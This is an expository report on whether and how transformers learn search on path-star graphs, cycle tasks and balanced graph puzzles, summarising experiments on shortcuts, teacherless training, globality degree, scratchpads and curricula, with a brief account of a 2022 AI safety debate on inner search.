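# How search ability emerges when neural networks are trained on mazes and graph problems

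## What counts as search, and how its onset is measured

In computer science, search means finding a route from a starting point to a goal through a set of connected points. This report examines whether neural networks learn to search as they train on mazes and related puzzles, without anyone programming them to do so.

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly changes the weights to improve the network's answers to example problems. Researchers studying how planning develops favour small networks and artificial puzzles. They can generate as many puzzles as they need, they know the right answer to each, and they can save copies of the network during training and examine their internal workings afterwards.

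Here, search means computing an answer by following several steps through a graph or maze and selecting the option that reaches the goal. A shortcut is a rule that often gives the right answer in training without following the path, such as guessing from the number of connections a point has. Some networks learn to search, some learn a shortcut, and some never do better than guessing, however long they are trained. Researchers disagree about why. Much of the disagreement is about whether a network can learn search in small steps that each improve its answers, or must learn nearly the whole procedure before its answers improve at all.

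### Graphs, mazes and two ways to search them

A graph consists of points (nodes) and links between them (edges). In a directed graph, each edge runs one way only. A path from one node to another is a sequence of nodes in which an edge leads from each to the next, and a shortest path is one with the fewest nodes. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) gives these standard definitions. Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether any path joins two given nodes.

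A maze on squared paper is also a graph. Each cell is a node, and the list of edges contains every pair of neighbouring cells with no wall between them. A 5 × 5 maze has 25 nodes.

Breadth-first search visits every node one step from the start, then every node two steps away, and so on. It finds a shortest path to the goal but has to keep the whole frontier of the search in memory. Depth-first search follows one path at a time. It moves from the current node to an unvisited neighbour, marks that neighbour, and continues. At a dead end, it returns to the previous node and tries another way. If the maze has loops, the route it finds may be longer than necessary, but it has to remember only the current route and the marks. Ma and Sojoudi point out that this is harder than following a chain because the procedure has to choose among alternatives, keep track of what it has explored, and turn back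 when a branch fails.

Both procedures can also run from the goal to the start. The direction matters a great deal in the puzzle central to this research, though it seldom matters much in an ordinary maze.

### The path-star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the path-star graph as the smallest task that still requires looking ahead. It has a centre node and *k* arms of *m* nodes each, so *km* + 1 nodes in all. The input lists the edges in random order and specifies the centre and the goal, which is the last node of one arm. The network must give the path from the centre to the goal or, in stricter versions, only the first node of the goal's arm.

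Here *m* excludes the centre, as in *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026). Bachmann and Nagarajan count the centre, so their length is *m* + 1. A graph they describe as having degree 5 and length 5 has *k* = 5 and *m* = 4 in the notation used here.

Take *k* = 3 and *m* = 3, with node 7 at the centre and node 8 as the goal. The input lists nine edges:

1→8, 7→3, 9→4, 7→2, 5→1, 6→0, 2→9, 7→5, 3→6

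Three edges leave the centre, node 7, and lead to nodes 3, 2 and 5. These nodes look alike locally, since each has one edge coming in and one going out, and each begins an arm of the same length. A solver working forward has to follow the arms until one of them ends at 8. Working backward is much easier because every node except the centre has exactly one edge coming in, so the solver never has to choose. The only edge into 8 is 1→8, the only edge into 1 is 5→1, and the only edge into 5 is 7→5, which starts at the centre, so the answer is 5.

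The backward solution repeats one operation, "find the node before this one", and a longer arm only needs more repetitions. The lookahead is the number of steps a solver must follow before it can tell the right first move from the wrong ones, and in a path-star graph it grows with *m*. At *m* = 2 the puzzle is almost trivial, because the first node of the arm sits next to the goal in the list of edges and a single lookup finds it. Xu and colleagues leave that case out of their analysis for this reason.

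Once the first node is known, the remainder of the path is trivial: 5 leads only to 1, and 1 only to 8. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) accordingly places the whole difficulty of the task in the choice of the leading node. (Many networks learn the trivial part first, by a trick known as the Clever Hans shortcut.)

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) used a wider family than path-star graphs: directed graphs without loops. The network receives a start and a goal and must name the next node on a path between them. A high score on randomly drawn graphs of this sort is weak evidence of search, because choosing the next node usually requires looking only one or two steps ahead.

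### What a transformer does with the puzzle

Most of these experiments use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, and in these puzzles a token is usually the name of a node or a punctuation mark. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers that stores what the network has computed at that position. The network consists of layers, and each layer updates all the vectors. Attention, one part of each layer, moves information between positions. It updates each vector with information from the others, giving more weight to those that match it better. In the example above, the vector for the goal could pick up the 1 from the edge 1→8. A later layer could use the 1 to find the edge 5→1. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token.

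A single pass through a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many lookups it can do when each depends on the one before. A network's capacity is the longest path it can handle at its depth with the best possible weights. Capacity can exceed one step per layer, because a layer can join two stretches of path that earlier layers have assembled. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can decide connectivity in graphs with a diameter (the greatest distance between any two connected nodes) of up to 3^*L*. Two layers can therefore handle a diameter of 9, and three layers can handle 27. A network that writes out its moves one at a time needs even fewer layers, and Ma and Sojoudi construct a two-layer transformer that performs a full depth-first search this way.

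A network has the capacity for search if some setting of its weights would implement it, but training still has to find those weights. Discovery, which is finding a search procedure through training, is therefore separate from execution, which is running the procedure once the network has it. Most arguments in this field are about discovery.

Training aims to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A network that gives each of 100 possible node names a probability of 1/100 has a loss of ln 100, about 4.6. In a graph with three arms, a network that has learned only that the answer is a neighbour of the centre gives each neighbour a probability of 1/3, so its loss is ln 3, about 1.1. A network that always gives the correct answer a probability of 1 has a loss of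 zero. In each training step, gradient descent takes a batch of examples, calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes those changes.

### Dating the onset

Researchers follow a network through training by saving checkpoints, which are copies of all its weights at chosen moments, and testing each on puzzles the network has not seen. They also repeat the run with several random seeds, because the seed sets the starting weights, among other things, and runs that differ only in their seed can end quite differently. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that search can't be learned in that set-up, though a single successful run shows that it can.

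Accuracy has to be compared with the score for guessing, which is 1/*k* for the first node in a path-star graph. Xu and colleagues rescale accuracy so that 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect score. They credit a network with planning at a given *m* if it beats chance, at a significance level of 10⁻⁵, for at least one of five values of *k*. In their tests of graph size, Saparov and colleagues count a run as a success only if its training accuracy exceeds 0.995, and they report the share of 14 seeds that reach this level within 236 million examples, or about 920,000 training steps. A network whose accuracy is slightly but detectably above chance can meet the criterion of Xu and colleagues but not the stricter one of Saparov and colleagues. Such differences in thresholds partly explain some apparent contradictions between papers.

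Accuracy typically rises in steps during training. The small transformer that Xu and colleagues trained from scratch first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which brought its accuracy up to 1/*k*. Then it either learned the full procedure and reached a perfect score, or memorised its training graphs and never improved on new ones. A stretch in which the loss hardly changes is called a plateau, and a rise from near-chance to near-perfect performance within a small part of training is called an abrupt onset. Both also occur in tasks other than search. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found them in a one-layer transformer that learned to add neighbouring numbers in a list. They also found that the model's attention was already shifting toward the right positions during the plateau, so a flat loss curve doesn't necessarily mean that a network has stopped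 learning.

People often use the related term "grokking" loosely. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of all the equations in a division table (division modulo 97, where the numbers wrap around like hours on a clock). It answered its training equations almost perfectly before step 1,000, but needed close to a million steps to do the same on the equations they had held back. Grokking in this original sense is a delay between fitting the training examples and answering new ones correctly, and it presupposes a fixed training set that the network can memorise. Saparov and colleagues have no such set because they generate fresh graphs throughout training, so a long wait in their experiments is a plateau in the training loss itself. Bachmann and Nagarajan did use a fixed set, of 200,000 graphs, and they trained the models that needed less compute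 for up to 500 passes through it to make sure they didn't stop before a late breakthrough.

Scores don't show what happens inside a network, so researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier, on its internal activations to test whether they encode a given fact, such as whether a certain cell lies on the route to the exit. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear form of the method. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats probe results as correlational. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes.

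### Why search might not arrive in pieces

Search needs at least three parts: a record of what leads to what, a test for the goal, and a way to select. In the worked example, the record is the edge list in a form that allows lookups, the test links one arm to node 8, and selection outputs 5 instead of 2 or 3.

Gradient descent strengthens a part of a network only if that part already lowers the loss. A network that has learned only to look up the node before the goal can correctly find 1. But 1 is not among the possible answers, and the network cannot yet connect it with 5. Its best policy is still to guess among the three neighbours, so the lookup leaves the loss at 1.1.

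That picture is a little too stark, since a network's lookups can work part of the time. Suppose a task needs three lookups in a row, each works one time in ten, and the network makes a one-in-three guess whenever any of them fails. The whole chain then works once in a thousand, which lifts accuracy above one third by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Improving one lookup raises accuracy only slightly, so training has a nearly flat slope to follow. Once the other two lookups work nine times in ten, the same improvement raises accuracy 81 times as much. This toy calculation doesn't model a real transformer, but it shows how parts that improve steadily could produce a long plateau followed by a steep rise, and how a longer chain could make the plateau so flat that training never leaves it.

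A part can also be useful before the whole works. It may serve another purpose, as when a network that has to write out the entire path needs a record of edges anyway. Or the training data may contain smaller versions of the problem, such as arms with *m* = 2, which a single lookup solves completely. We call this second possibility decomposition, and much of the experimental work depends on whether it is present.

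### The 2022 exchange and the maze plan

Before most of these experiments, AI safety researchers debated whether training would produce search. A common argument was that it would, because training favours compact solutions and a search procedure is a compact way to handle many situations. They worried that a network that searches internally might search for something its developers did not intend.

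In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov disputed this argument. Human programmers like short programs, he wrote, and the shortest program for a problem is often a search, because program length doesn't account for running time. Gradient descent instead tunes a computation with a fixed number of serial steps and a fixed memory, so every operation spent comparing candidates is one that can't be used for a better direct rule. Vendrov expected bundles of heuristics in most settings, except in domains with few regularities to exploit. His example of such an exception was an agent in randomised mazes.

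In his reply, *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), John Wentworth first objected to Vendrov's definition of search as a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best. Wentworth defined search as anything that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it, and he argued that good search spends little effort trying out whole plans. He also gave two reasons to expect search in trained networks. First, general methods exist for producing heuristics. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide to which corridor to try. Second, search is recursive. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle contains a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, so one procedure that accepts any start and goal can solve all the sub-problems.

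Vendrov conceded some of the argument about heuristics and said that the post had substantially changed his view. He accepted the point about recursion only for recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly. An ordinary transformer has separate weights in every layer and would have to learn the procedure several times. He still disagreed about compactness because, in his view, training favours small weights, which are not the same as a short description.

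They never settled the definition, and *Searching for Search*, a post from November 2022, said that "we don't even know what 'search' is". Vendrov objected that Wentworth's version would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, a textbook method that solves systems of equations directly, without considering alternatives. The backward solution to the path-star graph doesn't consider alternatives either, so by Vendrov's standard a network that uses it is hardly searching. It does count as search under the working definition used here, because the network follows several steps and selects the arm that reaches the goal, but such a result is not evidence that the network considers alternatives.

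The two men did not really disagree about mazes, though, so mazes are a good test case. If networks fail to learn search even there, the cause is probably how they learn rather than the availability of a rule that takes less computation.

In 2023 a team formed at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, published a plan to look for search in transformers similar to GPT-2. They would train the networks on mazes written out as lists of connections, along with the start, the exit and the correct path. Their first mazes had no loops, so each had a single solution. A network could output a path that went through walls, and would have to learn from the examples not to. The team thought a network might memorise mazes, rely on heuristics or search, and considered it fairly plausible that no systematic search would appear.

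They based their proposed tests on those outcomes. They would score decisions at forks separately, because a corridor without branches requires no planning, and compare the network with a simple solver that obeys the walls and chooses at random at each fork. They would also try mazes of other sizes and mazes with loops, because a search procedure should transfer to these better than memorised patterns would. They would train probes to test whether the network already represents each cell as part of the future path. Their most ambitious proposal was to find the network's internal representation of the exit, if it has one, and edit it to see whether the network heads somewhere else.

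### Three views

The experiments since then have produced three main accounts of why some networks learn to search and others do not.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that when training rewards only the complete solution, a network is practically unable to learn the full search procedure, because a partly correct search earns no reward. Saparov and colleagues argue that a transformer can learn to search if its training puzzles are well chosen. Their puzzles are spread evenly from short lookaheads to long ones, which suggests that search develops from the easier cases. Ye and colleagues argue that shortcuts compete with search, with graphs within the network's capacity pushing it toward the real algorithm and larger ones toward guessing from the number of edges at a node.

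## The view that search is out of reach when only whole solutions are rewarded

This view rests mainly on two papers from 2024. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained language models to write out paths in path-star graphs, and the models did no better than picking an arm at random. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues trained transformers to decide whether two nodes lie on the same loop. Larger loops took so much longer to learn that their smallest network never learned the task for loops of seven nodes. Both teams attribute the failures to the lack of reward for an incomplete search, but Bachmann and Nagarajan trace that lack to the way language models are trained, while Abbe and colleagues trace it to the statistics of the task.

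### The Clever Hans shortcut

Critics often say that language models' errors accumulate. A model that gets each token wrong 1% of the time will make at least one mistake in about 87% of its 200-token answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that these critics assume the model has learned to predict single tokens well, and they looked for a task on which it never learns to do so.

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing, the standard training method, in which the network predicts each token of an answer while seeing the correct earlier tokens. In the graph from the previous section, where the path is 7, 5, 1, 8, the network already sees the 5 when it predicts the next node. It can therefore copy the 1 from the edge 5→1, and then the 8 from 1→8. Neither lookup requires it to know which arm leads to the goal. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic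 by tapping its hoof but was stopping at involuntary cues from its trainer.

The Clever Hans shortcut links one part of the answer to the next, whereas most known shortcuts link the question to the answer. Those shortcuts typically fail when the kind of puzzle changes, but the Clever Hans shortcut fails even on new puzzles of the kind the network trained on, because the network is no longer given the correct earlier nodes. More training data would not help, since the shortcut fits any number of training graphs.

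Transformers learn such lookups quickly, which removes a training signal for search. The later nodes of the path are also the intermediate results of the backward search, because a solver working back from 8 to 5 must first find 1. If the network had to work out the 1 from the graph and the goal alone, the loss on that token would reinforce its first backward lookup. Once the network can copy the 1, the loss no longer does this. Only the first node is left to learn, and copying cannot produce it because three edges leave the centre. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this node the indecipherable token.

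The scores can look deceptively good at this point. Suppose a graph has *k* = 5 arms of *m* = 4 nodes, and the network must predict the four nodes of one arm. A network that has learned the shortcut but cannot search gets the last three nodes right every time and the first one right one time in five, which comes to 80% per token. Its loss is ln 5 on the first node, the only one that requires search, and zero on the other three, for an average of ln 5 / 4, or about 0.40. A network that assigns equal probability to 100 node names starts at 4.6. Training has therefore removed more than nine tenths of the loss, yet the network writes out the right path only one time in five.

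To explain why training can't use that last 0.40 to find the search procedure, Bachmann and Nagarajan imagine a network that builds its procedure by choosing one operation from a list at each step, such as "find this node in the edge list and take the token two places before it". With |*C*| candidate operations and *l* steps, there are |*C*|^*l* possible procedures. A single wrong operation leads to an arbitrary place in the graph, so every procedure except the right one scores the same. With ten candidates and four steps, training would have to find the right one of 10,000 procedures by trial and error.

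This argument simplifies a good deal, because lookups can work part of the time, as in the earlier toy calculation, and the path-star graph needs the same operation at every step. Bachmann and Nagarajan concede that a network with a strong bias toward repeating one operation would have only |*C*| procedures to try, so the exponential figure doesn't strictly apply to the task they tested. They describe their case as empirical and conceptual, without a formal proof.

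### Testing the two stages

The experiments used three networks: GPT-Mini, a 12-layer transformer trained from random weights; GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer transformer pretrained on ordinary text; and Mamba, a recurrent network without attention. For each shape of graph, the networks were trained on a fixed set of examples and tested on new graphs of the same shape. On graphs with *k* = 5 and *m* = 4, they produced the correct path 19.1%, 19.4% and 20.2% of the time, respectively, compared with 20% for guessing. Mamba's failure suggests that the cause is not specific to transformers.

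To check that the networks were using the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a randomly chosen neighbour of the centre as the first node, usually on the wrong arm. The networks followed that arm to its end in 96% to 100% of cases, except on graphs with 20 arms, where they scored zero and had trouble fitting even the training data. When GPT-Mini was given the correct first node, it completed paths of up to 40 nodes with few errors, so accumulating mistakes did not explain its failure.

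Two further experiments tested the role of the first node. In one, the networks wrote the path backward, from the goal to the centre, so they could find each node from the previous one with a single lookup. In the other, GPT-2 Large had to output only the first node. The table gives the percentage of new graphs that GPT-2 Large solved. Its last column shows results for teacherless training, which removes the shortcut.

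| Arms (*k*) | Nodes per arm (*m*) | Chance | Ordinary training | First node only | Path written backward | Teacherless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 19 | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

In the column for the first node alone, the network fails just as badly even though there is no path to copy. This rules out the explanation that the network could learn the first node by itself if the shortcut didn't interfere, for instance by drawing the weights into a bad region. The shortcut does harm only by using up the supervision in the later nodes.

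The backward column shows only that the network can learn each lookup when it writes down every result before starting the next lookup. The forward version requires the network to chain four lookups in a single pass, and the backward column doesn't show that it can.

### Teacherless training

Teacherless training provides that evidence. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct earlier nodes in the input with identical dummy tokens, so the network had to produce the whole path from the graph and the goal. It had no earlier nodes to copy from, and every node of the path counted toward the loss.

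This worked in 5 of 18 combinations of network and graph shape. GPT-2 Large succeeded on four shapes, GPT-Mini only on the easiest (*k* = 2, *m* = 4), and Mamba on none. In most of the other cases the network couldn't fit its training graphs. The successes still show that a network of this kind can compute the first node in one pass, so ordinary training failed because it didn't discover how to do this.

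The order in which GPT-2 Large learned the nodes is stronger evidence. On graphs with *k* = 5 and *m* = 4, its accuracy rose earlier for nodes closer to the goal. We would expect this if the model was building the backward search one lookup at a time, because the node just before the goal needs one lookup, the node before that needs two, and each new lookup lowers the loss as soon as it works. The model learned to search in small steps here because the training rewarded each step. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) adds that models trained in the ordinary way begin to learn planning on a tree-shaped task that offers no Clever Hans shortcut.

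The networks may have failed under ordinary training because the first node gives no usable signal, as Bachmann and Nagarajan believe, or because they memorised the first nodes before a weak signal could take effect. They fitted nearly all their training sets perfectly, including the first nodes, which they can only have done by memorising them. After that, the training loss was close to zero and no longer pushed them toward search. Abbe and colleagues avoided this problem by generating new graphs at every training step.

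### The cycle task

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) relates the Clever Hans failure to the difficulty of learning parity, which is also the easiest example for understanding the argument of Abbe and colleagues. The parity of a set of bits is whether it contains an even or odd number of ones. Suppose the answer is the parity of ten particular bits in a random string of twenty. Knowing nine of those bits doesn't help predict the answer, because the tenth is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and changing it changes the answer.

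Abbe and colleagues wanted a graph problem with this property, which random graphs lack. They trained a transformer to say whether two nodes were connected in random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 edges, where connected pairs were one to four steps apart. It passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps. But answering "not connected" whenever the start has no outgoing edge or the goal has no incoming edge, and "connected" otherwise, gives about 82% accuracy. Almost all of the network's "not connected" answers fitted this rule. On graphs made up entirely of loops, where the rule is useless, the network's accuracy fell to 50%, even for nodes two steps apart.

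The cycle task removes such clues. Each graph is either one cycle of 2*n* nodes or two separate cycles of *n* nodes, with equal probability. Two nodes are marked, and the network must predict whether they are connected. In the single cycle they lie *n* steps apart, and in the two-cycle graph each lies in a different cycle. Every node has one edge in and one edge out, so counting edges does not help predict the answer.

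Seeing part of the graph doesn't help either. Fewer than *n* edges cannot complete a small cycle or connect the marked nodes in the large one. They form one or more paths, and because the node names are random, the same paths are equally likely in both kinds of graph. Any *n* − 1 edges therefore carry no information about the answer, and even *n* edges carry very little. For *n* = 7, there are 3,432 ways to choose seven of the fourteen edges. Only 2 of these form a complete cycle when the graph has two cycles, and only 14 form a single unbroken path when it has one.

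Abbe and colleagues trained transformers with about 10, 25 and 85 million weights on this task, using 512 new graphs per step, and counted the steps until accuracy reached 95%. The number of steps rose roughly exponentially with *n*. When *n* was 7 or more, the smallest network failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps, or more than 51 million graphs. Lack of depth was probably not the reason, because that network had six layers, enough for distances of up to 729 according to Ye and colleagues' formula for simplified transformers.

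### Globality degree

To describe what parity and the cycle task have in common, Abbe and colleagues defined the globality degree. Roughly, it is the smallest number of input tokens that give any useful hint about the answer. Let *X* be an input of *n* tokens and *Y* the answer. Choose a set *S* of *k* positions in advance, and write *X*[*S*] for the tokens at those positions. Let *P̂* be the histogram of the input, that is, how often each token occurs in it. The globality degree is the smallest *k* for which some *S* satisfies

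I(*X*[*S*], *P̂*; *Y*) ≥ 1/*n*^*c* for some constant *c*.

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much the chosen tokens and the histogram together reduce the uncertainty about the answer. The hint may get weaker as inputs grow, but no faster than a fixed power of *n*. (In the cycle task, *n* is the length of the small cycle, and the input grows in proportion to it.)

The definition includes the histogram because a transformer can easily average over its whole input. The parity of all the bits in a string therefore has a low globality degree, even though it depends on every bit, because the histogram gives the number of ones. The parity of a fixed half of the bits has degree *n*/2, and the cycle task has degree at least *n*.

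An answer can depend on many tokens even when the degree is low, as *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024) points out. The paper extends the measure to images cut into *n* patches and estimates that the effort of learning grows in proportion to *n*^*k*/α, where *k* is the degree and α is the amount of information in the best *k* patches. Learning is manageable if *k* stays at 2 or 3 as the inputs get larger, but soon becomes infeasible if *k* grows with *n*.

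Abbe and colleagues make a general conjecture that, except for some odd distributions of inputs, a transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the inputs grow. "Efficiently" means that the network size and the number of training steps grow no faster than a power of *n*. "Beat guessing" means having an advantage of at least 1/*n*^*c*, which can be far short of mastering the task.

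### What the theorem proves

Their first theorem proves the negative half of the conjecture for one variant of the cycle task. The graph has 3*n* nodes in *n* layers of three. The nodes form a single cycle with probability 2/3 and otherwise form three cycles of *n* nodes each, and the network must determine whether three marked nodes share a cycle. The edges form three strands that run through the layers. Each layer either keeps or rearranges the strands' order, and the last layer connects back to the first. There are three cycles if every strand returns to its own starting point, and one if all three have changed places.

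According to the theorem, a transformer of polynomial size cannot learn to do better than guessing in a polynomial number of training steps. The proof relies on symmetry. The network starts with random positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's place in the input, and each token can attend to all the others. No position is special at the start, so the real task is exactly as hard as a version with the rearrangements in a different order. Changing the order can change the answer, since swapping the first two strands and then the last two gives a different result from making those swaps in reverse order. The correct answers in these versions are therefore almost unrelated. No network can start with a useful bias toward all of them, so training on the correct answers produces nearly the same gradient as training on random ones. The expected squared difference between the two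 gradients shrinks at least as fast as 2^(−*n*/6), up to polynomial factors.

The theorem rests on fairly strict assumptions. It covers training on the exact average gradient over all inputs, or on very large batches, with limited numerical precision or some added noise. It also requires attention in both directions, whereas the networks in the experiments used causal attention, in which each token sees only the tokens before it. Abbe and colleagues say that causal attention, or positional embeddings that happen to suit the task, could make some tasks of higher degree learnable. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) lists the extension to causal transformers as a problem for further research. So no proof covers the original two-cycle task or the networks that failed at it, and the positive half of the conjecture is also open.

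Within those assumptions, though, the theorem limits what a transformer can learn through training. With enough layers, a transformer of polynomial size can compute anything that an ordinary computer can compute in polynomial time, including the answer to the cycle task. The theorem applies to these transformers too, so training doesn't find the weights that solve the task even though they exist.

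Later evidence suggests that this gap is common. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested seven theories of what transformers can do against the performance of trained transformers. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy, because the latter tend to rest on hand-built solutions that training may never find. On parity, their transformers failed to fit even the training examples, which suggests that the problem was training rather than capacity. They also warn that a theory can correctly predict a failure and still be wrong about its cause.

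### Scratchpads

If the difficulty comes from demanding the whole solution at once, it should go away when the network can write down intermediate steps that are checked during training. Abbe and colleagues tested this with three kinds of scratchpad, which is text the network writes before its answer.

With an agnostic scratchpad, the network can write anything before its answer, and the training loss depends only on the final answer. This gives the network more memory and computation but no guidance. Abbe and colleagues proved that such a scratchpad doesn't help on the three-cycle variant, under much the same assumptions as before, and they conjecture that it never removes the barrier.

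In an educated scratchpad, researchers choose the intermediate steps and train the network on each one. For the cycle task, the network followed the edges from the first marked node and wrote down each node it passed. It stopped when it reached the second marked node (connected) or returned to the first (not connected). Writing the next node requires only the current node and one edge, so the globality degree falls to 3 whatever the size of the cycle. Transformers then learned the task easily as *n* grew. The same approach worked for parity, where the network wrote down the running parity after each bit. This lowers the degree to 2, and transformers learned the parity of 200 bits out of 400.

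Abbe and colleagues describe the cycle scratchpad as depth-first search, but each node in these graphs has only one outgoing edge, so the network never has to choose a branch or turn back from a dead end. The researchers also supplied the procedure, so the result shows that transformers can learn to carry out such a search but does not show that they would discover it on their own.

What the network learned was also brittle. In one experiment, all graphs had 24 nodes, but the written path was 6 steps long in training and 12 in the test. The network soon reached perfect accuracy on the training distribution but failed on the longer paths, apparently because it had tied the procedure to a particular number of steps.

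Their remedy was the inductive scratchpad, which divides the text into states, each of which is the current node in this task. It blocks attention to everything except the question and the latest state, and it renumbers the positions so that every step looks like the first. The network then only has to learn how to get from one state to the next. With this scratchpad, the network handled the longer paths. Inductive scratchpads also let networks trained on additions of up to 10 digits add 18-digit numbers.

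### Where the barrier gives way

Both tasks are unusual by design. Every arm of a path-star graph looks the same from the centre, and every small piece of a cycle graph looks like every other. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same failure occurs in less artificial tasks. For example, a novelist may have to settle on a plot twist before writing the scenes that lead up to it, and a model that learns to predict the twist from those scenes may never learn to plan it. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) extends their argument to simpler, open-ended tasks, such as naming two siblings and then their parent, where the natural method is to pick the parent first.

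They also say a network might still learn the first node if the arms are very short, if the graphs are small enough for the network to memorise every arrangement, or if earlier training included path-finding with the steps written out. The largest model they tested was GPT-2 Large.

Later work has confirmed the failure on path-star graphs but also found exceptions. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the failure, including in the version with the first node alone, but also got some networks to learn the task with teacher forcing in altered settings. Xu and colleagues later found that a small transformer can learn the task for arms of three nodes but not of four. This fits the earlier results, since the shortest arms Bachmann and Nagarajan used had *m* = 4.

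Abbe and colleagues themselves found the simplest way past the barrier. They took the 10-million-weight network that had failed at *n* = 7 and trained it on an even mixture of cycle tasks from *n* = 2 to *n* = 7. It learned the sizes in order of difficulty, and its accuracy at *n* = 7 began to rise within the first 30,000 steps. They also tried a curriculum that started with the smallest size and added the next one whenever accuracy reached 95%. With this curriculum, the network reached high accuracy slightly sooner than with the mixture, although it began improving on the largest size later. A curriculum that dropped each size once the network had learned it was faster still, but the network forgot the smaller sizes.

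Abbe and colleagues consider this result consistent with their theory, because easy examples lower the globality degree of the training data as a whole. One in six graphs in the mixture has *n* = 2, and two edges can be enough to reveal a complete cycle in such a graph. A network that can follow only two edges therefore does better than guessing on the mixture, so training can reward this partial ability.

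## The view that search grows from easier cases

Abbe and colleagues treated their mixture of short and long cycles as a way around a barrier. Other researchers think transformers ordinarily learn to search from such mixtures, and they attribute the failures to training sets that leave out the easier cases. Most of their evidence comes from two studies. Saparov and colleagues trained networks on such a mixture, and the best ones searched graphs of up to 41 nodes almost perfectly. Arvid Frydenlund, in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found several small changes to training that make the path-star graph learnable. In both studies, success became rarer as the graphs grew.

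### How far ahead a puzzle makes a solver look

One of the examples that Saparov and colleagues give has five edges:

4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4, 2→3

The start is 8 and the goal is 6, and the network must name the next node on the path, which is 3. Two edges leave node 8, and a solver can choose between them in two ways. It can follow the edge to 3 and find the goal one step later. Or it can follow the edge to 4, run into a dead end at 1, and pick 3 by elimination. The definition of the lookahead *L* allows for both:

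*L* = min{|*P*|, max |*Sᵢ*|}

Here |*P*| is the number of edges on the path from the start to the goal. The *Sᵢ* are the other paths out of the start, which share no other node with *P*, and the maximum is the length of the longest. In the example, the right path and the wrong path are both two edges long, so *L* = 2. Without the edge 4→1, node 4 would be a dead end. The goal would still be two steps away, but a solver could rule out node 4 after one step, so the lookahead would be 1. In a path-star graph every arm has *m* edges, and *L* equals *m*.

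Saparov and colleagues made what they call naive graphs by putting the nodes in a line, giving each node one to four incoming edges from nodes further left, and picking a random start and goal with a path between them. The lookahead in these graphs is usually one or two steps. Larger lookaheads are exponentially rarer, and with 41 nodes a lookahead above 6 practically never occurs.

Their balanced graphs solve this problem by fixing the lookahead, *L*, first. The generator picks *L* uniformly at random and lays out a path of *L* edges from the start to the goal. It then attaches other branches of *L* or *L* + 1 edges to the start. A network could still exploit this graph's shape, because the start would be the only node without an incoming edge and every other node would have exactly one. The generator therefore adds a chain that leads into the start, along with extra nodes that have up to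 three incoming and three outgoing edges.

Saparov and colleagues trained four six-layer transformers on 883 million examples each. The first was trained on naive graphs, the second on balanced graphs, the third on path-star graphs in which both *k* and *m* varied, and the fourth only on balanced graphs with a lookahead of 12 or less. The table gives the percentage of new puzzles each one solved.

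| Training graphs | Naive | Path-star | *L* = 4 | *L* = 5 | *L* = 12 | *L* = 14 | *L* = 16 | *L* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Path-star | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, *L* ≤ 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

The columns headed by a value of *L* are for balanced graphs.

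The network trained on naive graphs scored 99% on new graphs of the same kind, but its accuracy on balanced graphs fell sharply once the lookahead reached 5, which was rare in its training data. An ordinary test, on graphs like those used in training, would not have revealed this failure. Accuracy rises back to about 50% at the longest lookaheads only because a 41-node graph has room for just two branches of that length, so a random guess between them is right half the time.

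The network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 scored 99% at a lookahead of 13, 96% at 14, 84% at 15 and 67% at 16, and was close to chance from 17 on. It had learned a procedure that works slightly beyond its training range, rather than one that works for paths of any length.

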